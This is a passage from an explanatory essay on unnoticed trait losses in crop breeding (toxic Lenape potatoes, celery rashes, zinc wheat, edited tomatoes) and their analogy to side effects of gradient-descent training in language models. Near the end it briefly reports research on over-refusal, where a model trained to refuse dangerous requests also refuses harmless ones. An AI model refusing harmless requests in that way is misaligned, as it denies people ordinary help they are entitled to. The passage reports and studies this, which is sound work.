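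A breeder who had measured the toxin could have kept a safer sibling of Lenape, because the toxin did not have to come with the solids. One sibling, Seminole, never exceeded 12 milligrams in three years of tests. When Sinden and Sanford crossed Lenape with another cultivar, 20 of the offspring ranged from 3 to 37 milligrams. Pleiotropy therefore does not explain the problem. Tight linkage is not needed to explain it either, because a plant only three generations from a wild ancestor may still carry many wild alleles that nobody has selected for or against.

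Breeders already had the means to check for glycoalkaloids. German chemists had measured them in 1924, after the 1922 crop made many people ill, and had proposed the limit of 20 milligrams. A 1946 survey had found 2 to 13 milligrams in 32 American cultivars. Chewing a small piece of raw peel can also reveal high levels without a laboratory. According to a Government of Canada (1974) guide, levels above 10 milligrams cause a slow burning sensation in the mouth, usually within 15 to 30 seconds, and levels above 20 burn immediately.

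### Testing after Lenape

Potato breeders now routinely check glycoalkaloids. USDA recommends a limit for new cultivars but does not require one. USDA bred Atlantic, a crisping potato, with Lenape as the male parent, and did not release it until repeated analyses had shown normal glycoalkaloid levels. The National Plant Germplasm System, the US public collection of crop plants, still keeps Lenape as its standard for a high-glycoalkaloid potato.

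Regulation changed less than this might suggest. In 1971 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave itself the power to review foods if breeding had significantly altered their composition. When the Environmental Policy Institute asked about the rule in 1984, an FDA official replied that the agency had handled inquiries case by case but had never taken enforcement action. Doyle also reports that in 1973 a National Research Council task force recommended testing new cultivars for known natural toxins before release. Nobody funded the larger study needed to follow up.

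Canada limits glycoalkaloids to 20 milligrams per 100 grams of fresh weight in all potatoes sold commercially, according to the Government of Canada's *Glycoalkaloids in Foods*. Such a limit also covers old cultivars, which a check on new releases would miss. Magnum Bonum, a nineteenth-century British potato, became popular in Sweden long after British growers had replaced it. Swedish sellers had to withdraw it in the 1990s because it was high in solanine, one of the main potato glycoalkaloids.

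Testing for known toxins can miss new ones. The National Research Council describes hybrids between the cultivated potato and a wild species that contained demissidine, a toxin found in neither parent. Reducing one toxin can also increase the risk of another. Doyle gives the example of cotton with little gossypol, a natural toxin in the seed. A breeder who tested only for gossypol would have recorded an improvement, but the seeds were more vulnerable to a fungus that produces aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen.

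### Celery and skin rashes

Celery contains psoralens, compounds that deter insects and protect against some diseases. They also make skin burn in sunlight. The National Research Council points out that breeders looking for undamaged celery, which shoppers prefer, may unknowingly pick plants high in psoralens because insects leave those plants alone.

*Phytophotodermatitis From Celery Among Grocery Store Workers* (Seligman, Mathias and colleagues, 1987) describes a March 1986 investigation of rashes at two Oregon supermarkets. The investigation found 19 cases among 48 workers who handled produce, all at one store. That store had recently held a sale that roughly quadrupled its celery sales. Of its 17 baggers, 16 had the rash. Baggers touched the cut ends of the celery and then carried shopping out to customers' cars in the sun. All six affected workers who used tanning salons had blisters.

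Three of the investigators rubbed celery from the store on their own arms and exposed the skin to ultraviolet light equivalent to about 30 to 45 minutes of midday sun. Cut ends from two of the three stalks caused a reaction in all three people, while uncut surfaces caused none. The cut ends of those two stalks contained 22 to 24 parts per million of psoralens, compared with the 1 to 2 parts per million that earlier studies reported for healthy celery.

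Federal researchers had been investigating such outbreaks since 1981, but their first two attempts had not identified the cause. The rash takes 12 to 36 hours to appear, and a mild case may leave only dark patches. In 1984 the CDC, the US public health agency, called skin disorders among supermarket staff widespread but largely unrecognised.

It is less clear that breeding was to blame. Seligman and colleagues linked the same brand to two earlier outbreaks, which suggests an inherited difference, but the unaffected Oregon store sold that brand too. According to the National Research Council, growing conditions affect psoralens more than the choice of cultivar does. *An outbreak of phytophotodermatitis due to celery* attributes unusually high levels in Israel to a late harvest. Heath-Pagliuso, Matlin and colleagues found in *Stimulation of furanocoumarin accumulation in celery and celeriac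 tissues by Fusarium oxysporum* (1992) that infected celery lines differed in these compounds, but the differences had little to do with how well the plants resisted the fungus. Selection for insect resistance could have raised psoralens in the Oregon celery, but nobody has shown that it did.

### How long discovery took

| Case | In use from | Side effect identified | Delay | What prompted the discovery |
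|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenape potato | 1967 | 1969 | 2 years | A potato breeder fell ill |
| High-psoralen celery | Unknown | By 1986 | About 5 years from the first outbreak investigated | Repeated rashes among shop workers |
| Texas-cytoplasm maize | Widespread by the 1960s | Suspected by 1963 in the Philippines, shown by 1968 in the US | Uncertain, but about a year from the first diseased US plants | Blighted plants next to healthy ones |
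| Tomato *u* gene | 1930 | 2012 | 82 years | Research on engineered tomatoes with dark green fruit |
| Maize root signal | Unknown | 2005 | Unknown | A laboratory test of what attracts nematodes |

Acute harm seems to have mattered most in getting breeders to look. Of the cases with known dates, the loss of sugar from the tomato mutation took by far the longest to discover, although breeders could easily measure sugar and still had green-shouldered tomatoes for comparison. Nobody became ill from a slightly less sweet tomato, so breeders had no urgent reason to compare them.

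Even when a crop harmed people, the cause could be hard to find. One sick breeder and one biochemist were enough to identify the problem with Lenape potatoes, because the toxin had an established test and a known normal range. The supermarket workers' rashes were harder to trace because they appeared a day or so after exposure, depended on sunlight and could have come from any of several vegetables. Investigators needed several outbreaks to narrow down the cause.

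Comparison plants helped most with Texas cytoplasm, because seed producers routinely grew susceptible and resistant plants side by side. European varieties served as the comparison for the maize root signal, but researchers first had to develop a way to detect the signal.

Five cases are too few to rank these factors with confidence. The table also includes only losses that somebody eventually discovered. Losses that are harmless in the short term and hard to measure are the most likely to be missing, so typical delays may be longer than those in the table.

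### Did breeders know and accept the losses?

Breeders probably knew about some losses and accepted them. Many modern tomatoes are "determinate" plants, which set their fruit over a short period and so cost less to pick by hand. Klee and Tieman report that the heavy load of fruit also makes the tomatoes less sweet. Seed companies also still sell hybrids with the *ripening inhibitor* mutation, despite its known effect on flavour.

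The 1973 task force wrote that breeding programmes had either ignored nutrition or put it second to yield and pest resistance. Breeders who ignored nutrition may not have known that it had changed. The vitamin C in some Californian tomatoes fell by 15 per cent when breeders adapted them to mechanical harvesting in the late 1960s, but Doyle's account does not establish whether the breeders knew this when they made their selections.

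People's reactions to the measurement are some evidence of what they knew before it. USDA withdrew Lenape within about a year of the toxin's discovery, which suggests it had not knowingly accepted the toxin in exchange for better crisps. Texas cytoplasm is a mixed case because its weakness was hidden at first, but seed producers who kept using it after the 1968 warning knowingly took some risk.

Tomato flavour is also a mixed case. Klee told Griffin that breeders and growers have had neither the tools nor the incentive to protect it. They could not tell how much flavour each new cultivar had lost, and with no incentive they may not have acted even if they had known. Better measurements would supply the tools but not the incentive. The breeders who kept protein high in hard red spring wheat had both.

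## Recovering lost traits without losing the gains

Breeders can sometimes restore a lost trait without reducing yield. Some trade-offs follow from physics or from how plants work, and breeders can't remove them by choosing different genes. Others exist only because of the alleles that breeders happened to keep.

The trade-off between yield and protein in wheat is partly unavoidable. Each kilogram of nitrogen makes about 5.7 kilograms of wheat protein. If a crop puts 120 kilograms of nitrogen into the grain on each hectare, a 6-tonne harvest contains 11.4 per cent protein and an 8-tonne harvest contains 8.6 per cent. A breeder can raise both yield and protein only by getting more nitrogen into the grain.

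Zinc is different because the amounts are tiny. Raising the zinc concentration of a 6-tonne-per-hectare harvest from 30 to 38 milligrams per kilogram takes an extra 48 grams of zinc per hectare, which displaces practically no starch. The roots still have to absorb the zinc and the plant has to move it into the grain, but breeders may be able to change the genes that control these steps.

### Where breeders can do better than natural selection

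Denison, Kiers and West argued in 2003 that breeders are unlikely to find simple improvements without a trade-off, because natural selection had millions of years to find them first. Denison supports this with an estimate in *Past evolutionary tradeoffs represent opportunities for crop genetic improvement*. If five mutations could make a given gene more active, about one plant in ten million would carry a new one. A square kilometre of maize has about five million plants, so one such mutant should appear there about every two years. Mutants like this must have arisen many times in the ancestors of crops, so if they are still rare, they probably survived or reproduced less well in the wild.

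Breeders can improve on natural selection when the plants that win in the wild don't make the best crop. The main example is competition between neighbours. A tall plant shades its neighbours and sets more seed, but a field of tall plants wastes material on stems. When researchers grew a short, high-yielding rice among taller, lower-yielding varieties, the short rice disappeared within three years. Farmers avoid this by sowing only short plants.

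Denison thinks the Australian wheat Drysdale works in a similar way. It uses water sparingly, which leaves more in the soil for later. In the wild, a neighbouring plant could take the saved water, but in a field of Drysdale all the plants benefit. It yields up to 40 per cent more than older varieties in the driest conditions and about the same in wetter ones. Denison predicts that Drysdale competes less well than its parent, and accepts that finding it a stronger competitor under all conditions would undermine his hypothesis.

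The same reasoning can reveal the drawback of an improvement that seems to have none. In *Beyond Red Queen Breeding*, Denison discusses maize that, with an added bacterial gene, reportedly yielded 6 per cent more in drought. The plants grew their leaves more slowly early in the season, which left more water for the critical weeks of flowering. In a wetter year, slower leaf growth might reduce yield.

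Weiner (2019), in *Looking in the wrong direction for higher yielding crop genotypes*, also sees conflicts between what helps the individual plant and what helps the crop as the best opportunity for breeders. He argues that for most stresses from the physical environment, what helps one also helps the other, so natural selection has probably already made the available improvements. Denison, in *Evolutionary tradeoffs as opportunities to improve yield potential*, briefly reviewed cold and drought tolerance and found no evidence that crops had improved on their wild ancestors without a trade-off.

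Denison's *When can intelligent design of crops by humans outperform natural selection?* describes two other opportunities. Climate, soils and pests have changed, so a variant that failed in the past may succeed now. Genetic engineers may also eventually make changes too radical ever to have arisen in the wild. Even C4 photosynthesis, a major redesign of the leaf, is not radical enough by Denison's standard, because it has evolved at least 31 times.

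This argument is about new improvements, whereas an allele that a crop has lost had already survived in the wild. The breeder wants to combine that allele with large fruit or high yield, a combination that natural selection would have done little to favour. So the argument doesn't rule out recovering lost traits, but it is a reason to find out what the current version of a gene does for the plant before changing it.

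### Selecting on yield and zinc together

If a population still contains alleles for both traits, a breeder can select on both with a selection index. The standard version is the Smith-Hazel index, named after H. Fairfield Smith, who proposed it for plants in 1936, and Lanoy Hazel, who developed it for animals in 1943. The breeder scores each plant by multiplying its measurements by a set of weights and adding the results. The formula for the weights is:

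b = P⁻¹Ga

- a lists how much the breeder values a one-unit improvement in each trait.
- G is the table of genetic variances and covariances from Lande's equation.
- P is the same kind of table for the traits as measured, including environmental effects. P⁻¹ is its inverse, which corrects for overlap between the measurements.
- b lists the weights that make the score match the plant's true genetic value as closely as possible.

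Suppose the two traits are yield and zinc concentration, with the numbers from the earlier example of a correlated response. Their heritabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, their genetic correlation is -0.4, and the breeder selects the top tenth. The measured traits have a correlation of -0.2. Both traits are measured in phenotypic standard deviations, and the breeder values a unit of zinc half as much as a unit of yield, so a is (1, 0.5).

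Ga for yield = (0.5 × 1) + (-0.179 × 0.5) = 0.411

Ga for zinc = (-0.179 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.021

Multiplying by P⁻¹ gives the weights:

Weight on yield = (0.411 + 0.2 × 0.021) ÷ 0.96 = 0.432

Weight on zinc = (0.2 × 0.411 + 0.021) ÷ 0.96 = 0.108

The expected change in each trait is i × Gb ÷ σ_I, where σ_I is the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.424. Yield rises by 0.81 and zinc falls by 0.14.

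In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog published a restricted index, which finds the best weights that leave a chosen trait unchanged. With two traits, this fixes the ratio of the weights. The expected change in zinc is zero when:

(-0.179 × weight on yield) + (0.4 × weight on zinc) = 0

The weight on zinc must therefore be 0.447 times the weight on yield. With weights of 1 and 0.447, σ_I is 1.011, and yield rises by 1.755 × 0.42 ÷ 1.011 = 0.73.

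| Method | Change in yield | Change in zinc |
|---|---|---|
| Select on yield alone | +0.88 | -0.31 |
| Index that gives zinc no value | +0.89 | -0.41 |
| Index that values zinc half as much as yield | +0.81 | -0.14 |
| Restricted index that holds zinc still | +0.73 | 0 |

Holding zinc constant reduces the gain in yield by about 17 per cent. Over ten generations, if nothing else changed, yield would rise by 7.3 standard deviations instead of 8.8, and zinc would stay level instead of falling by 3.1.

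If the breeder measures zinc but assigns it no value, the population loses a third more zinc than if nobody had measured it. Low zinc in this population is a slight sign of good genes for yield, so the formula gives zinc a negative weight, which slightly increases the yield gain.

How much the restriction reduces the yield gain depends heavily on the genetic correlation. If the correlation were -0.8 and the other numbers stayed the same, yield would rise by only 0.26, about 70 per cent less than under selection for yield alone. At -1, yield could not rise at all without lowering zinc. But even a correlation of -1 would not prove that the trade-off is physically unavoidable, because the correlation describes only the alleles in that population, and a new allele could weaken it.

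When the correlation between two traits is weaker than -1, some plants do better in both than the trend predicts. *Burning questions for a warming and changing world* describes choosing these plants as selection "orthogonal to the direction of the trade-off". It also recommends combining alleles that help in one environment and do no harm in others.

Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021) explains that the index formula requires true values for the population, but breeders usually have to substitute estimates. A bad estimate of the genetic correlation would let zinc drift even under the restricted index, so the breeder has to keep measuring zinc.

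### Sweeter tomatoes with fewer seeds

Tomato breeders have long faced a trade-off between size and sweetness. Cultivated tomatoes are 10 to 100 times as large as their wild ancestor's fruit, and less sweet, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-English press release *大きさを犠牲にすることなく、より甘みを増したトマトの開発* (2024). Particular alleles contribute to the difference in sweetness, in addition to any dilution. *A 21-bp InDel in the promoter of STP1 selected during tomato improvement* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) linked differences in soluble solids to 21 letters of DNA that some tomatoes have and others lack. This variant is in a region that controls the activity of a neighboring gene, and it was selected during crop improvement.

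In 2024, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues compared cultivated and wild tomatoes and found another cause, the genes *SlCDPK27* and *SlCDPK26*. Both code for kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other proteins. Chae, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Managing Trait Trade-Offs in Tomato Breeding Through Genome Editing* that these kinases act on a sucrose synthase, an enzyme that helps the ripening fruit accumulate sugar. The added phosphate speeds up the enzyme's breakdown, so the fruit accumulates less sugar.

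Zhang's team disabled both genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Glucose and fructose rose by up to about 30 per cent, with no detectable loss of fruit weight or total yield, and a consumer panel found the fruit sweeter. Size and sweetness were therefore less tightly linked than breeding experience had suggested. The edited plants did produce fewer and lighter seeds, but the seeds still germinated well.

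The loss of seed is a new drawback, but the researchers measured and reported it. It may not matter to a grower who sells fresh fruit, but a company that produces tomato seed could lose money. Chae and colleagues conclude that the edit shifted part of the tradeoff from the fruit to the seeds. The seed loss may also explain why wild tomatoes kept these brakes, since a plant with fewer and lighter seeds will probably leave fewer descendants.

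The edited plants could also have a hidden weakness to stress. Lv, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The role of calcium-dependent protein kinase in hydrogen peroxide, nitric oxide*, reduced the activity of *CPK27* (another name for *SlCDPK27*) by about 70 per cent in tomato seedlings. These seedlings grew like unaltered ones in good conditions. Tomato plants normally withstand 4°C better after three days at 12°C, but the altered seedlings gained less of this protection.

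Disabling the gene also made tomato plants less tolerant of drought, according to *Phosphorylation of sugar transporter TST2 by protein kinase CPK27 enhances drought tolerance* (2024). Song, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in Protein Kinase Regulation of Stress Responses in Fruits and Vegetables* that the leaves shrivelled badly after ten days without water. During the drought, the mutant plants contained less soluble sugar than normal plants, the opposite of what Zhang's team found in the fruit.

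These experiments altered only *CPK27*, so they do not show how the sweeter tomatoes, which lack both kinases, would respond to drought or cold. If those tomatoes are more sensitive to either, a yield trial in mild weather with plenty of water could easily miss it. Breeders can check by growing edited and unedited plants side by side with little water and on cold nights. Any added sensitivity may matter little in a heated, irrigated greenhouse.

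### Correcting the side effects of high-lysine maize

High lysine content in maize is a new trait rather than a recovered one, but it shows that breeders can sometimes correct a side effect even when a single gene causes it. People have to get the amino acids lysine and tryptophan from food, and ordinary maize contains less than half the recommended amount of each. The shortage comes mainly from zeins, storage proteins that contain very little of either. Zeins make up about 60 per cent of the protein in the endosperm, the starchy bulk of the kernel, according to *Maize Biofortification Approaches for Fighting Malnutrition in Sub‐Saharan Africa*.

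In the 1960s researchers found that a natural mutation, *opaque-2*, greatly increases both lysine and tryptophan. The normal gene codes for a transcription factor that affects one of the main zeins and many other genes. Kernels with the mutation contain less zein and more of the other proteins, which are better balanced. Rats and pigs did better on this maize, but *Pullulanase and Starch Synthase III Are Associated with Formation of Vitreous Endosperm* reports that most of the lines never reached the market. Their yields were low, and their soft, chalky kernels attracted insects. *Development of High Tryptophan Maize Near Isogenic Lines Adapted to Temperate Regions* reports that the kernels also cracked easily and suffered from ear rots.

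Since this was pleiotropy rather than linkage drag, breeders looked for other genes that would harden the kernel. CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat breeding centre in Mexico, pioneered this work by keeping the *opaque-2* mutation and selecting plants whose other genes, called modifiers, made the kernels harder. *Characterization of phi112, a Molecular Marker Tightly Linked to the o2 Gene* describes the resulting quality protein maize as combining better nutrition with good performance in the field.

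This took decades, partly because many genes affect hardness. *Multinutrient Biofortification of Maize (Zea mays L.) in Africa* explains that breeders have to manage three sets of genes together: two copies of the *opaque-2* mutation, modifiers that keep lysine and tryptophan high, and modifiers that harden the kernel. Researchers were still mapping modifiers in 2025 (*Identification of QTLs associated with opaque2 modifiers influencing kernel opacity, kernel hardness*). The mutation is also recessive, so pollen from ordinary maize in a neighbouring field can undo the benefit in the kernels it fertilises.

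### Zinc-enriched wheat

Wheat breeders have raised zinc without an obvious loss of yield. HarvestPlus, an international programme that develops more nutritious crops, set a target of 38 milligrams of zinc per kilogram of grain. In pooled field studies, Devkota and colleagues compared bread wheats bred for high zinc with ordinary cultivars.

| | Ordinary wheat | Zinc-enriched wheat |
|---|---|---|
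| Median yield (kg per hectare) | 3,130 | 3,352 |
| Median zinc (mg per kg) | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Median iron (mg per kg) | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Median protein | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| Chance of reaching the zinc target | 24.0% | 44.7% |

On these medians, a hectare of zinc-enriched wheat produces about 118 grams of zinc, compared with 93 for ordinary wheat, so a smaller harvest doesn't explain the higher concentration. Iron and protein were also higher, as expected, because the three nutrients are usually positively correlated.

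The comparison does not prove that breeding for extra zinc did not reduce yield. The yield figures come from 14 or 15 studies and the zinc figures from 20 or more, so they do not always come from the same fields. The zinc-enriched cultivars may also have the advantage of being newer. If breeders had selected only for yield, the newer wheats might have yielded more, as in the worked example.

Even typical enriched wheat falls short of the zinc target. Without zinc fertiliser, 82 per cent of landraces reached it, compared with 28.5 per cent of released cultivars. Landraces often yield less, so some of their advantage may come from having less grain to dilute the zinc. Farmers can make up much of the difference with fertiliser. Compared with ordinary fertiliser, spraying zinc on the leaves raised grain zinc concentration by 54 per cent, and treating both leaves and soil raised it by 65 per cent.

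Field trials in India and Pakistan also showed gains from both methods. *Agronomic biofortification of genetically biofortified wheat genotypes* reports that the enriched cultivar PBW-1-Zn had 14.1 per cent more zinc than the local standard in India. With zinc sprays, the average across both countries reached 48.6 milligrams per kilogram. Breeding still has an advantage for poor farmers, because they pay nothing extra each season if they can save seed from their own harvest.

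Genetic evidence also suggests that the trade-off between zinc and yield is partly avoidable. *A novel, major, and validated QTL for grain zinc concentration* identifies a genome region that affects zinc independently of yield traits in tetraploid wheat, the group that includes durum and wild emmer. Breeders could use such a region to raise zinc without necessarily lowering yield.

### Seed banks and wild relatives

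Breeders often find lost alleles in seed banks, which dry and freeze seed from landraces, old cultivars and wild relatives. *Mineral nutrients in plants under changing environments* reports zinc levels from 14 to 190 milligrams per kilogram in tested wild emmer. Breeders carried high-zinc genes from wheat's ancestors into modern lines partly through "synthetic" wheats, which recreate the ancient crosses that produced bread wheat.

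*The 4T and 7T introgressions from Amblyopyrum muticum and the 5Au introgression* describes how researchers raised zinc and iron in Malawian wheat with chromosome segments from two other wild relatives. In tomatoes, researchers compared 725 samples and found a rare allele associated with flavour.

A seed bank has to store seed from enough plants to include rare alleles. Suppose an allele makes up 5 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population. A sample of 30 plants has 60 copies, so the chance of missing the allele is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. For an allele at 1 per cent, the bank would need about 150 plants to keep the risk that low.

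Linkage drag from a wild allele fades slowly, because the wild stretch around the allele shrinks only when chromosomes exchange segments at a point close to it. Two genes are one centimorgan apart if they separate in about 1 per cent of reproductive cells. After t backcrosses, the wild stretch on each side of the allele averages about 100/t centimorgans, if the chromosome is long enough.

Five backcrosses leave a total of about 40 centimorgans of wild DNA around the allele, and ten leave about 20. Those five extra rounds reduce the share of wild genome elsewhere from about 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Breeders can speed this up by using DNA tests to find plants in which an exchange happened close to the allele, but they may still bring in unwanted genes. Chae and colleagues describe large and sometimes unexpected changes in tomato chemistry after breeders introduced disease resistance from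 wild relatives.

### What gene editing avoids

Researchers can use gene editing to change the relevant DNA letters without changing the neighbouring genes, as Ezura and Park did when they repaired *SlGLK2*. This avoids linkage drag, but they must first identify the right letters. If they edit a neighbouring gene by mistake, they may not recover the trait.

Gene editing is still subject to pleiotropy, but researchers can sometimes choose a gene with fewer side effects. Two tomato genes, *SlGAD2* and *SlGAD3*, code for similar enzymes that make GABA, a compound breeders want to increase for nutritional reasons. When researchers made the *SlGAD2* enzyme more active, GABA built up in the leaves, and the plants grew less and produced less fruit. Editing *SlGAD3*, which is more active in fruit, raised GABA in ripe fruit about 7- to 15-fold without reducing flowering or yield.

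An edited gene may also interact badly with alleles already in the crop. Early farmers spread a weakened version of the tomato gene *EJ2* that has little effect by itself. Breeders later introduced a mutation in a related gene, *J2*, to remove a joint in the fruit stem and make harvesting easier. Together, the two variants made the flower clusters branch too much and reduced fertility. Testing the *J2* mutation only in plants with a normal *EJ2* would not have revealed the problem.

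Researchers can also start with a wild plant and add the traits that make it a useful crop. One team edited six genes in a wild tomato, which produced larger and more numerous fruit while keeping its high lycopene content. Another team edited four stress-tolerant wild tomatoes, which kept their disease resistance or salt tolerance. Chae and colleagues caution that the six-gene experiment did not test whether all the wild plant's other useful traits survived. This approach leaves fewer lost traits to recover, but it could cause new losses that go unnoticed.

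### What recovery depends on

Conventional breeding needs a preserved plant that still has the lost trait, but breeders don't have to know what causes the trait. Wheat breeders could select grain with more zinc without first identifying all the genes responsible. If nobody has kept a suitable plant, breeders may be unable to restore the trait this way. The wild ancestor of the Lenape potato had already disappeared when researchers wanted to test it for toxins.

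Gene editing requires a better understanding of why a trait was lost than crossing does, but breeders are less reliant on finding a living plant that still has the trait. Researchers can sometimes repair the broken gene or use one from another species, such as the oregano gene that restored a root signal in maize. Some traits can be recovered by either method. For example, wild emmer still carries the working version of *NAM-B1*, and researchers know enough about the gene to attempt a repair.

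With both methods, breeders have to measure whether the lost trait has returned and whether the crop has kept its earlier gains. In quality protein maize, for example, hard kernels are easy to see, but ordinary maize has them too. Breeders who selected for hardness without testing for lysine or tryptophan could gradually return to ordinary maize without noticing.

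## Gradient descent compared with selective breeding

One set of weights produces everything a language model does, so adjusting them to improve one answer will usually change others too. The formula for the size of these changes closely resembles Δz = Gβ, Lande's equation for selection on many traits. Comparing the two helps show which causes of unnoticed trait loss in breeding could also operate in training.

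### How training on one input changes another output

Suppose a network produces a single number, f(x), for each input x. When a developer trains it on one input, gradient descent moves each weight by an amount that depends on how steeply the error changes with f(x) and how steeply f(x) changes with that weight.

Moving the weights also changes the output for a different input, x′. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives:

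change in f(x′) ≈ −η · K(x′, x) · (slope of the error with respect to f(x))

Here η is the learning rate and K is the neural tangent kernel, which is the sum over all weights of each weight's effect on f(x) times its effect on f(x′). If the two outputs depend on entirely different weights, K is zero and training on x does not affect f(x′). Otherwise, the outputs move in the same direction when K is positive and in opposite directions when it is negative.

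The formula is accurate only for small steps. Its error is proportional to the square of the learning rate η, so halving η halves the predicted change but cuts the error to a quarter.

A language model produces a list of probabilities instead of one number. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the formula to this case, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it step by step. The change starts with a push equal to the gap between the target and the model's prediction. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.2, the push towards that word is 0.8, but at a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01. The kernel determines how much of the push carries over to the other input, and a final factor keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

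Ren demonstrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. This side effect arose because fours and nines are similar enough in shape that their outputs depend on many of the same weights.

Ren found that the kernel's measure of which inputs are alike usually matches people's judgment. In language models, however, the kernel can also link texts that people would consider unrelated, such as passages on different subjects that the same model wrote.

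### The kernel and the G matrix

With many inputs, the formula becomes Δf = −ηKg, where Δf lists the change in each output and g lists the slopes of the error. Its terms match those in Lande's equation.

| | Breeding: Δz = Gβ | Training: Δf = −ηKg |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The average of each trait | The output for each input |
| Direct pressure | Selection on the trait | Training on the input |
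| Diagonal entries | The trait's own genetic variance | How strongly training on an input changes its own output |
| Off-diagonal entries | Genetic covariance between two traits | How strongly training on one input changes another output |
| Source of the side effects | Shared or linked genes | Shared weights |

If nobody trains the model on x′, the entry for x′ in g is zero, so any change in the model's output on x′ comes from the off-diagonal entries of K. Trait Y fell for the same reason in the earlier breeding example.

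Both tables are symmetric. The covariance between starch and protein is the same whichever trait a breeder selects for. Similarly, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, in a single training step, one example influences another as much as the second influences the first.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both selection and gradient descent from the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

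change in average = Cov(w, θ) + E(w · Δθ)

θ is an individual's trait value and w is its relative success at leaving descendants. The first term is the effect of selection, which changes how common each kind of individual is. The second covers changes in the trait values themselves, such as differences between parents and their offspring.

Frank rewrites the selection term as a "force" multiplied by a "metric". The force is the slope of performance with respect to each trait. The metric is a table that converts these slopes into changes. In Lande's equation, it contains covariances. Frank then shrinks the population to a single individual, which has no variation, so the metric has to come from somewhere else. Plain gradient descent uses ηI, a table with η in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so each weight moves in proportion to its own slope, regardless of the other slopes.

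The same difference appears when we write the two tables in terms of individual weights and genes:

K = J · Jᵀ

G = J · V · Jᵀ

J is a table of how strongly each output of a network responds to each weight, or how strongly each trait of a crop responds to each gene, assuming that the genes' effects simply add up. Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. V, which appears only in the breeding formula, lists how much each gene varies in the population and which genes' alleles tend to occur together. If every plant carries the same allele of a gene, that gene's entry in V is zero and selection can't change the gene, whereas gradient descent can change any weight that affects the error.

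G changes as selection uses up variation, and K can also change during training. In theory, K stays nearly constant if a network is extremely wide and starts from suitable random weights. Language models only partly meet these conditions, but *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found that a fixed kernel often describes fine-tuning well when the developer presents the task as a meaningful prompt. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can keep fine-tuning close to what a fixed kernel predicts by penalising movement away from the original weights.

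Longer training is harder to predict. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predicted that one example's influence on another could peak sharply or change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and they confirmed this in a small model. Ren assumes only that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable. A developer who measured K once and relied on it throughout training could repeat the mistake of forecasters who used early heritabilities to project changes in Illinois maize.

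### A side effect with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights. Behaviour A depends on them through (1, 0), so it rises with the first weight and ignores the second. Behaviour B depends on them through (−0.3, 1), so raising the first weight by 1 lowers B by 0.3, and raising the second by 1 raises B by 1. The kernel between them is:

K(A, B) = (1 × −0.3) + (0 × 1) = −0.3

A developer who wants more of A and ignores B takes a step of 0.1 along A's gradient, which changes the weights by (0.1, 0).

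Change in A = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

Change in B = −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03

Ten such steps would raise A by 1 and lower B by 0.3. But the developer could instead change the weights by (0.1, 0.03).

Change in A = (1 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.03) = 0.1

Change in B = (−0.3 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.03) = 0

A rises by the same amount and B does not change. The second step is about 4 per cent longer. If the developer kept the step length at 0.1, A would rise by 0.096, so protecting B would reduce the gain by about 4 per cent. The restricted index in the earlier breeding example protected zinc in the same way, but reduced the gain in yield by 17 per cent.

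The developer can find the second step only by measuring B. A does not depend on the second weight, so A's gradient with respect to that weight is zero.

Some methods for editing models use this principle. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts edits to weight changes that should leave a chosen set of other knowledge intact. Like the restricted index, it can protect only what someone has chosen to include. AlphaEdit and Ren and Sutherland's work both received outstanding paper awards at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

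Protecting one behaviour may worsen another. Suppose an unwanted behaviour, C, depends on the weights through (1, 1). The first step raises C by 0.1, and the step that protects B raises it by 0.13. A developer who tests only A and B would record a complete success and miss the rise in C, much as a cotton breeder who tested only for gossypol would have missed the greater risk of aflatoxin.

### Which routes exist in training

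Pleiotropy has a close counterpart in training, where a single weight can affect a great many outputs, so different outputs normally share causes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the kernel formula to over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones. To keep the calculation manageable, it follows only the first word or piece of a word in the reply.

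These links may be less permanent than pleiotropy in a plant, because further training can change which weights a behaviour depends on. This could weaken an unwanted link or create a new one after the model has been tested.

Plain gradient descent has no counterpart to chromosomal linkage. Neighbouring genes are inherited in blocks, whereas training adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the error.

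Some other training methods, such as Newton's method, do coordinate changes to the weights. Newton's method uses a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the table would have a billion billion entries, so developers cannot use it in full on large language models. Each entry describes how changing one weight alters the other's effect on the error, which has nothing to do with inheritance.

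Training data can produce an effect that looks like linkage. If people tend to rate long answers higher, the model may learn to write at length as well as to answer correctly. This association is in the examples, so developers can weaken it by adding good short answers and bad long ones. To separate two linked genes, a breeder has to find a plant in which the chromosomes have exchanged segments at a point between them.

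Competition for limited resources in plants has a partial counterpart in models, where behaviours share a limited number of weights. With only two weights, the developer in the example can't raise A without changing B or C. A third weight might make this possible. Large models have far more weights, so they should have more room to change one behaviour without affecting others, though training may not use it. Unlike a plant's carbon or nitrogen, a weight is not used up when it contributes to a behaviour.

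The probabilities a model assigns to possible replies must add up to one, so it can't make one reply more probable without making others less so. Similarly, a kilogram of maize can't contain more of one component without containing less of another.

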